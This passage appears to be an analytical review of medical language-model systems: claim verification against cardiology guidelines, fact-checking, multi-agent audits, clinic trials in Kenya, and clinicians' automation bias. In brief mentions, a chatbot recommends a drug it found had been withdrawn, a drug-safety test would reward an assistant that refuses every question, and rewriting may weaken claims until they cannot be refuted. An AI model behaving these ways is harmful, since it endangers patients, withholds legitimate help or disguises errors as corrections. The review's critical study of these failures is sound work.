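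Cases may be harder because of poor search as well as poor reasoning. A long history contains many details that match irrelevant passages. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, the search found support for 40% of must-have statements for patients' questions but only 26% for exam cases. A system can therefore fail on a case before the model starts to reason. Retrieval also has less to add when the model already knows the answer. In the tests by Li and Zhu, it raised GPT-4o's score from 57.2% to 78.3% on questions about research abstracts, where the search could find the source, but only from 86.5% to 89.3% on US licensing cases. On a set of medical knowledge questions that were not patient cases, GPT-4o already scored 93.1%, and retrieval lowered the score slightly to 92.5%.

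The evidence suggests that the right passage is nearly enough for lookup questions, where most remaining errors come from failing to find it. For patient cases, the passage is necessary when the model cannot state the rule without it, but the model must also identify which of the rule's conditions the patient meets. A direct test would ask about each recommendation in a set twice, once as a lookup question and once through a patient case. Both times, the model would receive the guideline's exact wording with no explanation of how it applies. Any difference in errors would then come from applying the rule, because the model would not have to search for it.

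## Checking each claim after the answer is written

A system can also use the guideline after the model has answered. Software splits the answer into single claims and searches the guideline for evidence on each one. A verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with the passages found. If a passage contradicts the claim, a model rewrites the claim and the check starts again. Researchers call this verify-and-revise. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier general-purpose method, RARR, which corrects unsupported claims while trying to preserve what the author meant.

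When a model retrieves passages before answering and still makes an error, it is often hard to trace the error to a particular sentence or passage. Checking the answer afterwards gives a verdict, a passage and a reason for each claim, but the method's reliability depends on the verifier's accuracy.

### A blood-pressure claim in the loop

Suppose a doctor asks what systolic blood pressure to aim for in a 60-year-old man with hypertension and no other illness. The system checks answers against the 2021 prevention guideline of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). *Blood pressure control* (De Backer and De Backer, 2021) gives the guideline's target as 120 to 130 mmHg for ages 18 to 69. From age 70, the target is below 140 mmHg, and down to 130 if the patient tolerates it.

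1. The model answers from memory that this 60-year-old has hypertension and that treatment should bring his systolic pressure below 140 mmHg.
2. A second model splits the answer into claims. The man's age and diagnosis are facts about the patient, which no guideline can confirm, so the system leaves them alone. The target for adults under 70 is a claim about the guideline.
3. The software searches with that claim and retrieves the five closest passages, including the table of targets.
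4. The verifier chooses between "supported", "refuted" and "unverifiable". The row for ages 18 to 69 gives 120 to 130, so it refutes the claim.
5. The model rewrites the answer with the correct target. The software splits and checks the new version, and stops when the verifier refutes nothing or after three rounds of correction.

The same table allows pressures up to 140 for patients over 70 and for those with kidney disease. A verifier that reads the wrong row could accept the error or refute a correct target. The result also depends on which edition the verifier uses. A target of "below 130" conflicts with the 2021 range, which includes 130, but fits the range of 120 to 129 that the ESC introduced for most treated patients in 2024.

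### The audit of 606 flagged claims

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked the verifier's flags by hand, whereas most evaluations of this method assume that the verifier is right. They used 160 questions on the guidelines for valvular heart disease (2025), atrial fibrillation (2024), cardiomyopathies (2023) and prevention (2021). Of these, 100 described patients from 89 published cases and 60 asked for facts. An internist reviewed all the questions.

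GPT-5.4 answered each of the 160 questions in six or seven sentences without documents, under instructions to be specific and not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model from 2025, split the answers into claims and judged them against 627 guideline records that the team had checked by hand. The team put each answer through four versions of the search and ran the whole experiment three times. This gave 480 starting answers (160 × 3) and 1,920 runs (480 × 4), each with its own final answer.

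On the first check the verifier refuted 606 claims:

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline (a true hallucination) | 284 | 46.9% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| The claim was correct according to another source, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| The claim followed a different edition | 37 | 6.1% |

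Anyone who trusted the verifier would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were. A hospital that wants answers to follow its current edition would also want the 37 claims from other editions flagged, but counting those flags as useful raises the useful share to only 53%.

Across the four searches, 44.7% to 50.6% of flags were true hallucinations. The best search used small chunks and looked only in the guideline section the question was based on, but real questions don't come labeled with a section. With about 150 flags per search, the six-point difference could also be due to chance.

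Other verifiers also flag too much. In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of which contained one error. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 91% of the texts with errors, but only 55% of its flags were right, which implies that it also flagged about three quarters of the correct texts. Flagging every text would have made 50% of the flags right. Supplying three related texts from the same collection cut the share of correct texts flagged to about 50%, while having several agents debate the verdict raised it above 80%. He, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent visibly contributes to a debate when it proposes an error, but not when it agrees that a text is fine. They had removed the texts that seven leading models all judged correctly, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary text should be lower.

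Verifiers do better on narrower tasks. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 received each claim with its cited reference and judged whether the reference supported the claim. Its agreement with three medical experts was fairly high (κ = 0.79). In the cardiology study, the verifier also had to work out which of five passages applied, and to which patients.

### Shifted thresholds and missed errors

The 284 hallucinations were repeats of 59 distinct errors, because the same mistake often appeared under several searches or in several runs.

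| Type of error | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | 25 (42%) | A wrong cut-off, dose or boundary |
| Strength or logic | 14 (24%) | For example, "should be considered" became "is recommended" |
| Class or level | 8 (14%) | A wrong formal grade for the recommendation or its evidence |
| Population | 6 (10%) | Correct advice for too wide or too narrow a group |
| False attribution | 6 (10%) | A citation to a part of the guideline that does not contain the content |

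False attribution is the only error that is clearly invention. More often, the model seemed to recall the guideline slightly wrongly, giving a value from an older edition or a neighbouring threshold. A clinician could easily overlook such an error. Software that compares the answer's numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved text might catch more of these errors. Masimov and colleagues estimate that it would have caught four of the five errors they later found among accepted claims.

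A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The paper recommends three runs wherever missing an error would have serious consequences, since each run costs less than two cents per question. Each run apparently began with a newly written answer, so a run may have missed an error only because its answer did not contain it. The gain from three runs therefore doesn't show how many more errors a hospital would find by checking one answer three times. The list of 59 is also incomplete, because it includes only errors that the verifier flagged at least once.

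### Harm done by correction

The loop ended with the verifier refuting no claims in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the search. This doesn't show that the model fixed its errors, because it may instead have weakened claims until they were too vague to refute.

Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations and narrowed 8 to more defensible claims. Another 6 remained unresolved, 4 became wrong in a new way, and the remaining 3 were unchanged or had mixed outcomes.

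The verifier also refuted 75 distinct correct claims, and rewriting turned 15 of these into errors. In the blood-pressure example, the verifier might use the row for patients over 70 and refute the correct target of 120 to 130. The writing model is instructed to fix every refuted claim, so it would change the target to "below 140". If the next check used the same row, it would approve the new error.

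After the last round, 76 claims in the final answers were still flagged. The audit found that 27 of these flags were false alarms and 49 marked real errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%. Another 26 were original hallucinations that the loop had failed to remove, three came from other editions, and three were new.

Repeatedly checking and revising an answer may add errors. On general reasoning tasks, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse at recognising correct answers with each round of self-correction, and eventually introduced more errors than they fixed. A single score for the final answers would not show this, so a study should report how many errors self-correction fixed and how many it introduced.

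### What the 1.7% error rate leaves out

The 49 genuine errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, which gives the paper's headline rate of 1.7%. Hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold. Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers. Both claim counts leave out every error that the verifier accepted.

To estimate the number of errors among accepted claims, the internist reviewed 100 of them without seeing any model's verdict and found five errors. The sample deliberately overrepresented claims that a second model had disputed, so the researchers adjusted for this and estimated an error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 452 errors (range 95 to 963), or nine times the 49 errors behind the headline figure.

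There were about 7.4 accepted claims per answer (14,274 / 1,920). If errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one accepted error is

1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 ≈ 21%

At the ends of the confidence interval, 5% and 40% of answers would contain an error. If each affected answer contained three errors, about 8% of answers would be affected. These estimates assume that accepted claims reached the final answer unchanged. They also exclude omissions and claims that the verifier labelled unverifiable, which nobody sampled.

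The missed errors also reduce the benefit of the loop. On the central estimate, the number of wrong claims fell by about a third, from 736 before correction (284 + 452) to 501 after it (49 + 452). Across the confidence interval, the fall ranges from 19% to 62%.

These estimates rest on one internist and five errors, two of which were the same mistake. None of the five was made up. One gave a blood-pressure target that left out 130 mmHg, so it may have been right under the 2024 guideline. The repeated mistake put a threshold for rapid atrial rhythms at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Nobody graded the errors for harm, so the 21% is not a rate of dangerous answers. It does show that 1.7% is much too low an estimate of the share of answers containing any error.

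The study also never gave GPT-5.4 the guideline before it answered, so the study cannot show whether checking afterwards works better than retrieving first.

### Checking answers that already used retrieval

A cancer study combined the two methods. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, first released as a preprint in 2025, had GPT-4o answer with retrieved guideline passages. The system then split each answer into a median of seven facts, searched again for each fact, and rewrote those it judged false. Human raters checked the verdicts and compared the answers before and after:

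| Question set | Wrong facts found | "False" verdicts that were right | Hallucinations found | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning (50) | 78% | 66% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, test set (60) | 47% | 100% | 38% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour board cases (40) | 46% | 85% | 25% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 0% | 7.7% | 3% |

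The abstract reports hallucination detection of up to 80%, but that figure comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for tuning. GPT-4o found at most half of the hallucinations. These rates are based on small numbers because answers with retrieval contained few hallucinations. In the test set, hallucinations made up about 2% of 404 facts, or roughly eight, and the system found three of them.

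In every set, a larger share of the flags was right than in the cardiology study. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different models, guidelines and questions. The four worked examples in GPT-4o's prompt probably don't explain the difference, because they helped it find more of the wrong facts but also made it reject more of the correct facts.

The largest improvement, in half of the tumour board answers, also has the weakest evidence, since one medically trained scientist rated those answers under supervision, whereas four blinded physicians rated the test set. It is still plausible that checking helps more with complicated cases, because guidelines seldom contain a ready-made answer to them.

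Vladika and colleagues also compared their system with self-refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without checking each claim against newly retrieved evidence. On an automated test of guideline adherence, GPT-4o scored 25.4 at first, 26.5 after fact-checking and 28.3 after self-refine. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, rose from 20.2 to 24.6 with fact-checking but only to 21.0 with self-refine. The two methods did about equally well with recent Gemini models. Some of the benefit with a capable model may therefore come from writing a second draft. Unlike self-refine, fact-checking links each statement to a source, but it used about ten times as many tokens as the first answer alone.

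### Auditing by several agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents, which can be copies of one model with different instructions. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) built such a system to stop models from recommending withdrawn drugs. One agent answers, another extracts the drug's name, and a third searches the web for bans and safety alerts. If the search finds a ban or alert, the first agent tries again, up to three times, and refuses if no safe option remains.

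The test consisted of 103 multiple-choice questions whose marked answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given their strongest warning. Five open-weight models made unsafe recommendations on 90% to 99% of the questions when they answered alone, and on 36% to 41% with the audit. This is a large fall, but even with a system built for this problem, the models still made unsafe recommendations on more than a third of the questions.

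The test also cannot detect excessive caution. A system that refused every question would have received a perfect safety score, because the set contained no ordinary questions with a safe answer. Some refusals may have been wrong, since a drug with a strong warning can still be the right choice for some patients.

In a few separate examples, commercial chatbots with web search also chose withdrawn drugs. GPT-5.3 found that one drug had been withdrawn and recommended it anyway. An auditor that can reject an answer could help in such cases, because the failure came after the search had succeeded.

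*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a benefit in stroke care that does not depend on refusing to answer. Its multiagent system had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a single model, and an omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 38.5%.

### A second verifier and selective human review

The cardiology team had GPT-5.4 repeat 906 of the verifier's decisions with the same passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of them (κ = 0.505). GPT-5.4 also refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it refuted 113 of the 235 correct claims that the first verifier had wrongly rejected. If the system rewrote a claim only when both models refuted it, the share of its corrections that target true hallucinations would rise from 47% to 61%, but it would leave 50 true hallucinations in place.

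A second verifier may be more useful for choosing which claims a person should review. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted. The internist found three of the 11 wrong (27%), compared with two of 89 undisputed claims (2.2%). A clinician who reviewed only the disputed claims would read about one claim for every four answers.

Masimov and colleagues suggest that having a clinician review the disputed claims could catch most of the remaining errors, because GPT-5.4 had refuted three of the five errors that the internist found and called a fourth unverifiable. But disputed claims were heavily overrepresented in that sample. When the sample is weighted as it was for the 3.2% figure, reviewing the disputed claims would find about a third of the missed errors. Sending the clinician the unverifiable claims as well would find more, but the clinician would have more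 to read.

The choice of second model matters. In tests on biomedical claims, *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found that one of two model judges agreed very poorly with human annotators' verdicts. A second model may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. The cardiology study ran this risk because GPT-5.4 judged answers it had written itself. Ordinary software can check simple rules without this problem. *PathWISE* (2026), which turns clinical flowcharts into computer-readable rules, uses a compiler to reject undefined terms and invented medical codes. A compiler cannot tell when a valid threshold has been applied to the wrong patient, so a model or a clinician still has to check that.

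Clinicians who review claims should see which ones the verifiers disagreed about, not just a finished answer with references. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted incorrect advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one.

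## Trials and audits in working clinics

A benchmark measures only the quality of the answers. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, and panels of physicians rated the replies. In a clinic, an answer affects a patient only if the clinician has entered the right details, sees the advice and acts on it, and many patients recover whatever the clinician does. A field study measures the combined result of all these factors.

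However, field studies are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a tool caused one death in every 10,000 visits. A trial in which 4,700 patients saw a clinician with the tool would have about a 37% chance of including at least one such death, which would be hard to distinguish from deaths that would have happened anyway. A clinic network with 400,000 visits a year would have about 40 deaths caused by the tool each year.

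### The Kenyan trial

The main evidence on patient outcomes comes from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

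AI Consult runs GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in the background of the electronic record. It reads what the officer types and returns a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Its instructions tell it to follow Kenya's national treatment guidelines, but the researchers describe no step that retrieves them, so the trial did not test retrieval.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each reported event.

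Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated effect in the same model was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

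The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the tool arm and 29 in the control arm. That gap of 32 patients is larger than the difference in failures between the arms, which was eight. They also excluded 254 visits, mostly because the patient might have seen an officer from the other arm.

In a review of records from 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan, compared with officers without it. But the software let officers copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so reviewers may partly have been grading the model's own text. The trial found no difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure.

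### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

In the raw counts, the odds of treatment failure were 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. The two ratios probably differ because the mix of clinics differed between the arms. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool arm and 8.6% in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%, respectively.

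An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 21 of 700 (3.0%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 7 of 700 (1.0%) | 2 of 300 (0.7%) |
| Both clinics | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic but worse overall, because 70% of the tool's patients attend the high-risk clinic. This is Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes it by comparing patients within the same clinic. Adjusting for officers also keeps a few officers with unusually many failures from dominating the result.

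Something similar probably happened in Kenya, since the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The adjusted ratio is still the better one to use, but the raw and adjusted ratios conflict less than they appear to. Even without allowing for clustering by officer, the raw ratio has a confidence interval of about 0.81 to 1.43, which overlaps heavily with the adjusted ratio's interval, and neither ratio establishes benefit or harm.

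### Unsafe alerts and rare events

To check the advice itself, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the outputs behind red alerts, the most serious kind:

| Panel's rating | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The last two groups make up 4.2% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 5.6%). This rate measures unsafe advice rather than unsafe care, because officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases.

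An audit of red alerts can't measure the tool's overall error rate, because it leaves out visits where the tool showed a green signal despite a mistake. Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, so an audit limited to alerts could miss most of the serious mistakes.

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths). Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In a comparison the researchers added afterwards, 14 patients in the tool arm and 17 in the control arm died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The data therefore fit anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling.

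Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistance "was safe", which is stronger than the evidence allows. In the discussion, they warn that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and it had no non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that researchers agree in advance to tolerate.

They also cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events. A standard formula gives a similar answer. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each arm needs about

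7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. For a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, that is about 55,000 per arm, or 110,000 in total. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, which makes each one less informative. With the allowance that the Kenyan trial used for this, the total rises to about 164,000.

### The earlier study of 39,849 visits

An earlier study in the same network found clearer benefits, but it mostly measured clinicians' errors instead of patients' outcomes. From January to April 2025, Penda gave a nearly identical version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. The prompt contained a summary of relevant guidelines, so this version did not retrieve them either.

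A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, they found fewer errors of every type among officers who had it:

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
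| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the physicians saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Most of the errors the physicians marked evidently did not leave the patient noticeably unwell a week later.

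This may explain why the later trial found no clear effect on patients. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 12.7% of them, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial designed to detect a fall to 1% would usually miss a change that small.

The error reductions are uncertain. The reviewers could judge only what the officers had written, and the tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end of the study, notes by officers with the tool had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (κ = 0.22). With GPT-4.1 as an automated judge, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, larger than in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language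 model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The effect also depended on persuading officers to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the software faster, appointed staff to coach their colleagues and showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved. The later trial added no such incentives. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its control arm had probably used the tool for weeks. If they kept what they had learned, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

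Korom and colleagues also measured how often a green signal was wrong, which the trial's audit could not do. When the tool's last signal on treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits, compared with 68.1% when it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 20.5% and 46.2%. The signals were informative, but a green one was weak evidence that the care was correct.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three cases it had failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of those, an officer prescribed a drug that should not be used in early pregnancy. Such reports include only problems that somebody notices and connects with the visit.

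Some officers wanted the advice to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, and one had encountered problems with meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies. Retrieval might help with this, but neither study tested it.

### An audit of summaries from patient records

A 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), evaluates a tool from Epic, a maker of electronic record software, at seven hospitals. The tool takes its content from patient records rather than guidelines, but the study measures how often it adds claims that its source does not support in routine use.

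The researchers built software that split each summary into single claims and checked them against the record. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. Physicians had checked the software on 295 other claims and agreed with 96.95% of its verdicts. If it was equally accurate on the 671 summaries, the true rate is between about 9% and 15%. But those 295 claims came from only five summaries, so its accuracy elsewhere is uncertain.

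The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so this figure does not show how many clinically necessary facts the summaries left out, and it does not support Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool ignores more than 94% of the patient's history. Its inconsistency is a clearer problem. When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

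### Search tools for clinicians

OpenEvidence is probably the most widely used retrieval system in medicine. US physicians send it more than a million questions a day. Two evaluations from June 2026 had conflicting results on whether it is better than a general-purpose model.

A study by Viswanath and colleagues found that general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on all three sets of questions tested. On one set, the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). The companies behind the clinical tools objected to the study. Spichak (2026), a news report in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, quotes a cofounder of OpenEvidence who complained of data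 contamination, which usually means that the test questions were in a model's training data. UpToDate, a clinical reference whose AI product was also in the study, called the sample small and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had published their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set.

The other evaluation reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence at work. This avoids the problem of researchers writing questions from the guideline that the system searches. For each question, physicians in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which system had written them. The score for each system is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost:

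| System | Accuracy score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

These scores show which answers physicians preferred, not how often the answers were wrong. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time. The remaining 40% were ties, which could mean that both answers were right or that both were wrong. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and rate them on five scales, which left little time to check sources.

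Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may explain part of its low score. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about the same length.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, and about half of the physicians who responded had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among those without an account and on questions from HealthBench (14.1 points), but it still led in both cases, so favouritism among users is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study compares whole products, as the Almanac study did, so it cannot show how much retrieval contributed.

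*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, reports that the tool sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. The tool did best on structured questions based on guidelines, and its accuracy varied on complex cases. It also tended to reinforce clinicians' decisions more than change them, and if it mostly confirms existing plans, it will have little effect on patients, however accurate it is.

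### Systems that search a hospital's own guidelines

Retrieval from local guidelines suits antibiotic prescribing because the right drug depends partly on which bacteria in the area are resistant. In 2026, researchers in Oxford built an assistant that answers from the antibiotic guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals. It uses gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model small enough to run on the hospital's own computers.

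The assistant answered 186 of 200 simulated questions. An automated judge rated 87% of these answers fully correct, 8% partially correct and 5% incorrect. Without the guidelines, the same model was fully correct on 11% of those 186 questions. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, was fully correct on 46% of all 200 questions without them. The earlier objection about circular tests applies here because the reference answers followed Oxford's own guidance.

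Infection specialists also reviewed the assistant's answers to 66 questions written by people. They rated its answers to the 57 questions covered by the guidelines as fully correct in 46 cases, partially correct in 10 and incorrect in one. The assistant identified only five of the other nine questions as outside the guidelines. It was less accurate on complex cases, such as patients with kidney problems. These results come from tests rather than patient care, and the developers say the assistant needs more work and further safeguards before routine use.

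Since September 14, 2026, Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run a platform called LLENS on its internal network. Its model, Kimi K2.6, can search and read 7,954 files of hospital manuals, billing rules and clinical guidelines. Before it went live, Enda, Saito and colleagues tested it on 180 questions and reported the results in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026). Accuracy was 10.7% with no documents, 81.3% when a single keyword search supplied ten passages, and 97.2% when the model chose what to search for and read and could run code to count or filter the results.

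About three quarters of the improvement over the single search came from questions that required counting or filtering across documents, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%. On simple lookups, the single search already scored 96.3%. The developers wrote the questions themselves with help from AI models, and only two of the six document groups were clinical practice guidelines. Enda and colleagues have not yet reported how staff use the platform or whether it affects patients. They plan to measure time saved on routine work first, and quality of care and patient outcomes later.

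Other hospital projects are at a similar or earlier stage. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* (Morales, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for a São Paulo hospital's antibiotic guide. In *Clean & Clear* (2025), a London project, seven ward doctors assessed a guideline chatbot, but only in simulated situations.

The study closest in design to a trial of guideline retrieval is a simulation of antibiotic prescribing by Waldock and colleagues, described in iatroX's *Ask Eolas and Antibiotic Prescribing*. It involved 45 participants at one hospital and used 45 invented cases, so it could not measure effects on patients. According to Eolas Medical's *AI in Healthcare*, the developer's own account, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use the hospital's guidelines as PDFs, a guideline app, or an assistant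 that retrieves from the same guidelines. The PDFs are the right comparison for a hospital because most of its clinicians use them today.

No published trial appears to have tested whether adding guideline retrieval to a medical language model changes patients' outcomes. The existing field evidence comes from tools without retrieval, as in Kenya, or from tools that work on patient records. In the earlier study, Penda's software, AI Consult, also ran silently for officers in the control group and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A hospital could start to fill the gap in the evidence in the same way, by silently running two versions of a tool on the same visits, one with guideline retrieval and one without, and having physicians compare the advice. This would measure the effect of retrieval on real cases without exposing patients to the results, but only a trial could show whether better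 advice improved care.

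## How often clinicians catch a wrong answer

Developers and hospitals usually defend an imperfect tool by saying that a clinician reviews its output. How well that review protects patients depends on the share of wrong answers clinicians catch. If 4% of a tool's answers are wrong and clinicians catch half of them, errors remain in 2% of answers after review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, and researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice.

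### Doctors who received planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to criticise their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references, both or neither. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw recommendations with errors inserted for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the answers.

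| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases. Most doctors were therefore not misled by most of the errors, though some may have avoided them only because they didn't consult ChatGPT. About 70% of participants in each group did consult it, according to NEJM Clinician.

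The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the 18-point fall combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice, and we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better on their own. The trial also can't show whether training helps, because every doctor received it, although Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference.

Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

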